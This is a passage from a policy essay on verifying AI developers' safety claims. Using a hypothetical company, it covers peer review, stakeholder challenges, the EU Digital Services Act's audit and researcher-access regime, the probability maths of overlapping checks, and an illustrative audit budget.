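Auditors can also back-check a sample of peer reviews. Suppose the 20 companies that sell chatbots to dentists have reviewed one another, and an auditor repeats four of the reviews, chosen at random. If the peers had overlooked serious faults at five companies, the auditor would have about a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it found an overlooked fault, it would recheck everything the same reviewers had approved. New Zealand's organic scheme adds random outside audits for this purpose, and the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, used old peer reviews to choose targets for its first inspections. But Lennox and Pittman found that once those inspections began, many firms left the peer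 review programme, and the firms with the worst reviews were the most likely to leave. If peer review is voluntary, adding an audit may drive out the companies that most need reviewing. A back-check also adds little if the auditor uses the same checklist as the peers.

A third arrangement lets stakeholders contest the audit before it is final. The auditor publishes a draft scope, takes comments for a month and answers each one in writing. The nurse who found the dangerous dose could ask why the test plan contains no local brand names. After the fieldwork, she and other registered stakeholders see the draft conclusions with trade secrets removed. They can submit evidence but can't edit the text, and an independent panel decides whether the auditor has more work to do. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, has long let interested parties comment on draft assessments and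 take formal objections to an independent adjudicator. AI safety audits have no well-established equivalent. Larkfield already sees a draft of its own audit, so showing a draft to other stakeholders would remove an advantage the company has over them. The main dangers are that the process causes delays and that the group with the most free time dominates it.

Outsiders can also watch for trouble between audits and trigger a new one. The parties agree on the triggers in advance, for example when three people who don't know each other reproduce the same serious failure. A body other than Larkfield decides whether a trigger has been met. In a partial example from Italy, the communications regulator asked the European Commission to assess Google's AI search features after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*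 (2026). The Commission still had to decide what to do.

Frequent monitoring needs a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose a watchdog sends Larkfield's filter 3,000 harmful requests every week and calls for an audit if it finds at least two failures in the same week. A filter that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about an 86 per cent chance of triggering at least one call for an audit in a year. If the watchdog had to repeat the result with 3,000 new requests before calling for an audit, that chance would fall to about 7 per cent.

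### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act combines paid audits with checks by outside researchers. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services must assess its "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance. The European Commission receives the audit report, and the company publishes a version of it.

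Article 40 of the act lets researchers collect what is publicly accessible on the service or apply to a national regulator for internal data. To get internal data, they must study systemic risks, be free of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Under the European Commission's rules, the company may suggest how researchers should get access, but the regulator decides.

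In principle, these checks make up for each other's weaknesses. The auditor can inspect code and question managers, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers have no client to please and pick their own questions, but they see only the data they asked for. If they found that a safeguard didn't work, next year's auditor would know to test it.

The audits began first, with mixed results. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 reports, published in 2024, and found that three large accounting firms had written 17 of them. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. On systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process, not whether the process reduced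 harm.

Auditors also tested the same legal duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, the accounting firm EY accepted users' stated ages. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated how the company told minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't get enough evidence about every change to TikTok's recommendation system. It gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits, while EY gave the other platforms positive ones despite comparable difficulties. The study covers only the public versions of the four reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

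Outsiders can catch some of what such audits miss. Solarova and colleagues cite a test using accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok told these accounts that it was showing them 34 per cent of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have had no reason to doubt them. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run this kind of test themselves, with simulated users.

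The social network X showed how a company can escape a critical auditor. In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave X the only negative opinions on systemic risk. X declined to follow its recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO withheld its opinion on the duties the Commission was already investigating, as guidance from its industry group tells auditors to do in many cases. Auditors had done the same in the first round for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. That concern is reasonable, but withholding opinions leaves the public without an auditor's view where there is most reason to want one.

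Conclusions became more favourable in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 79 per cent were positive, up from 72, and 6 per cent were negative, down from 11, though KPMG is itself one of the auditors. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 of 23 services with a negative overall opinion in that round. The figures are compatible because a single negative conclusion makes a service's overall opinion negative. Neither count shows whether companies behaved better or auditors became easier to satisfy.

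Some reports from the third round are now out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The company still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification. An auditor can evidently fault a paying client without losing it, but its opinion alone doesn't make the client change.

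Researchers have had much less success getting internal data. Before applications opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large services, that they expected to file 602 requests in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team filed on the first day, 28 October 2025. The regulator refused it in February because it failed five of seven conditions; for example, the team hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, filed another early request, asking how often people who see Google's AI summaries still visit other websites. According to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference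 in mid-September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any request for internal data. The first two rounds of audits therefore took place without the outside research that was supposed to complement them.

ChatGPT will soon fall under the same rules. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, so it is uncertain how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations. An audit limited to search would miss much of what people use ChatGPT for.

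### How much a second check adds

Suppose companies make 1,000 safety claims like Larkfield's and 20 per cent of them are false. Suppose also that an audit misses 30 per cent of false claims and never rejects a true one. It therefore clears all 800 true claims and 60 of the 200 false ones. The chance that a cleared claim is false is 60 in 860, or about 7.0 per cent.

A second check misses 50 per cent of false claims and also raises no false alarms. If its misses are independent of the audit's, it catches 30 of the 60 false claims that the audit missed. Both checks then clear 830 claims, of which 30, or about 3.6 per cent, are false. But if the second check misses every false claim that the audit missed, all 60 remain, and the chance that a cleared claim is false is still 7.0 per cent.

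In general, if p is the prior chance that a claim is false, m is the share of false claims the audit misses, and s is the share of those misses that the second check misses too, the chance that a claim is false after two clean results is

p × m × s / (p × m × s + 1 − p).

Only the second check's performance on the false claims that the audit missed matters, so its overall miss rate doesn't appear in the formula. A group of nurses might catch 40 of the 200 false claims. If all 40 were among the 60 that the audit missed, only 20 of the remaining 820 claims would be false, or about 2.4 per cent. The nurses would then be more useful after an audit than the other check, even though they would be less effective on their own.

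In practice, nobody knows s. One way to estimate it is to plant faults in test copies of a model and see which ones both checks miss, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

Checks tend to miss the same faults when they share tests, access, funding or assumptions. If the auditor and a rival developer use the same 520 harmful prompts, neither will find a failure that those prompts don't provoke. If the auditor and an evaluator rely on Larkfield's list of models, both will miss a model that isn't on it. Two firms that want next year's contract may both describe a late test as a minor problem. Shared assumptions are harder to spot. EY audited Facebook, and KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress. Both firms followed the same industry guidance and withheld opinions on the same kind of duty, so hiring a second firm that used that guidance would have changed little.

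### When checks disagree

False alarms make disagreement harder to interpret. Suppose the second check also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true claims. Of the 860 claims that passed the audit, it would reject 80 true ones and 30 false ones. A claim that passed the audit and failed the second check would have about a 27 per cent chance of being false. That is nearly four times the chance after the audit alone, so the claim deserves investigation, but it is still more likely to be true than false.

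The investigator should first find out whether the two checks examined the same thing. They may have tested different versions of the model, taken place on different dates or used different definitions of harm. Suppose an auditor sends Larkfield's filter 30,000 random harmful requests and sees no failures, while a contest finds five failures in 500 requests in Tagalog. If only 1 in 500 harmful requests is in Tagalog, both results could be right. A filter that fails on 1 per cent of those requests and on no others has an overall failure rate of 1 in 50,000, well within claim A. Tagalog speakers are still getting a much worse filter, and the auditor should mention this in the report.

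If the checks did examine the same thing, the evidence should count for more than the number or status of the people behind it. Claim B is that every model passed, so one authentic record of a skipped test outweighs 59 clean ones. Taking a vote or averaging the verdicts would be a mistake. A neutral party should try to reproduce the finding by a fixed date, and until then the auditor should qualify its opinion on that point. Some disputes are about values, such as whether a false tip to the police is a serious incident. In those cases, the report should give both positions and state which definition the auditor used.

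### False comfort, empty participation and leaked secrets

A weak check can be worse than none if people trust it. Larkfield could advertise that auditors, rivals and 10,000 users had examined its model, and readers would assume that the chance of a false claim had fallen to 3.6 per cent when it was still 7.0 per cent. The auditor might also work less carefully, believing that others would catch its mistakes. The best response is to treat weak checks only as attempts to refute a claim, and to publish what each could have found. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit name the system, the behaviour it has to maintain, the conditions under which it has to do so, and the pass mark. Each audit should also state the limits of its conclusion. The 128 practitioners surveyed for the paper strongly supported nearly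 all of its 43 proposed requirements, but nobody has yet tested in real audits whether these help. Many readers will also look only at the headline and miss the stated limits.

Participation can easily become a formality, where a company invites public comment and then carries on as before. This already happens to some extent under the DSA. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of non-profits, complains that platforms don't say whom they consulted or whether the consultation changed anything. Liberties, a civil rights group, gave platforms recommendations after their first risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how the second reports dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

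*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a remedy based on four urban planning projects. A public ledger would link each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone could repeat on later versions. Community representatives could pause a feature within agreed limits, and contributors would earn credits as long as their tests remained useful. In the nurse's case, the ledger would show her report, Larkfield's repair and a test of brand-name questions that every new version had to pass. The hospitals could switch off dosage advice if a version failed. The power to pause is the most valuable part, because a company can record advice carefully and still ignore it. No organisation has yet tried the ledger in full.

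Companies worry that more verifiers will mean more leaks. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Most of the stakeholders here also don't need confidential information. Nurses can contest a test plan without seeing the model's weights, and users can file reports without seeing anything internal. But even a draft scope could reveal that an unreleased model exists, so the public version might have to refer to "all models above a stated size" instead of naming them. Strict protection can also delay access. No researcher had received data under the DSA's conditions by mid-September, which is the main reason none had leaked through researchers.

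### Checks for Larkfield's three claims

For claim A, the audit firm hires specialist testers, since few accredited firms could do this work themselves. The testers draw 48,000 harmful requests at random from recent Larkfield traffic and remove personal details. They have to draw from all traffic because Larkfield's list of blocked requests leaves out the ones that got through. An AI grader marks the answers, and people read every answer it flags. The testers check the grader by giving it 300 harmful answers written for the purpose. If it catches all 300, then by the rule of three it probably misses no more than about 1 per cent of harmful answers. At most one failure in the 48,000 would then support claim A with roughly 95 per cent confidence.

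A neutral organiser also runs a contest, with extra prizes for languages and topics the main test barely covered, and adds secret tests from a rival developer. A weekly test of 3,000 requests checks for changes to the filter, with a second round to confirm any alarm. Claim A would still be uncertain for new kinds of attack and for harmful answers that neither the grader nor the people recognised.

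Claim B is about every model, so a sample isn't enough. The auditor compares the list of models with the company's computing records, examines all 60 files and interviews 40 employees. A public body picks a second team to re-examine 12 of the files, chosen at random. Employees can send tips to an outside office without going through their managers. These checks could still miss a well-coordinated forgery, or a model trained on computers that the records don't cover.

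For claim C, the auditor, the hospitals and Larkfield agree before the year begins on what counts as a serious incident and when the 72 hours start. The outside office keeps a dated copy of every report it receives, and the auditor compares the office's list with Larkfield's. Suppose Larkfield recorded 40 serious incidents and the office 30, with 20 on both lists, making 50 different incidents. The office recorded half of Larkfield's incidents, so if the lists are independent, it probably recorded about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of 60, with about ten on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both lists.

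The costs below are rough assumptions at $150 an hour, not quotations from real firms.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for claim A, with weekly monitoring | 300 hours, mostly automated | $45,000 |
| Contest | $40,000 in prizes and as much again to run it | $80,000 |
| Files for all 60 models | 8 hours each | $72,000 |
| Back-check of 12 files | 8 hours each | $14,400 |
| Interviews | 40 people, 2 hours each | $12,000 |
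| Matching incidents | 200 hours | $30,000 |
| Outside reporting office | Two full-time staff, 3,600 hours | $540,000 |

The total is about $793,000, or 0.16 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold in the Illinois act. The reporting office accounts for two-thirds of it, although users and employees submit reports for free. If each report takes an hour and a half, the least time curl's maintainers needed, two people could check 2,400 reports a year. The office for a popular chatbot would therefore need more staff or a reliable AI filter. Several developers could share one office and pay for it through a common fund.

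This budget doesn't cover assessing whether Larkfield's framework contains the right tests. All 60 models could pass every test on time and still have a dangerous ability that the framework doesn't mention.
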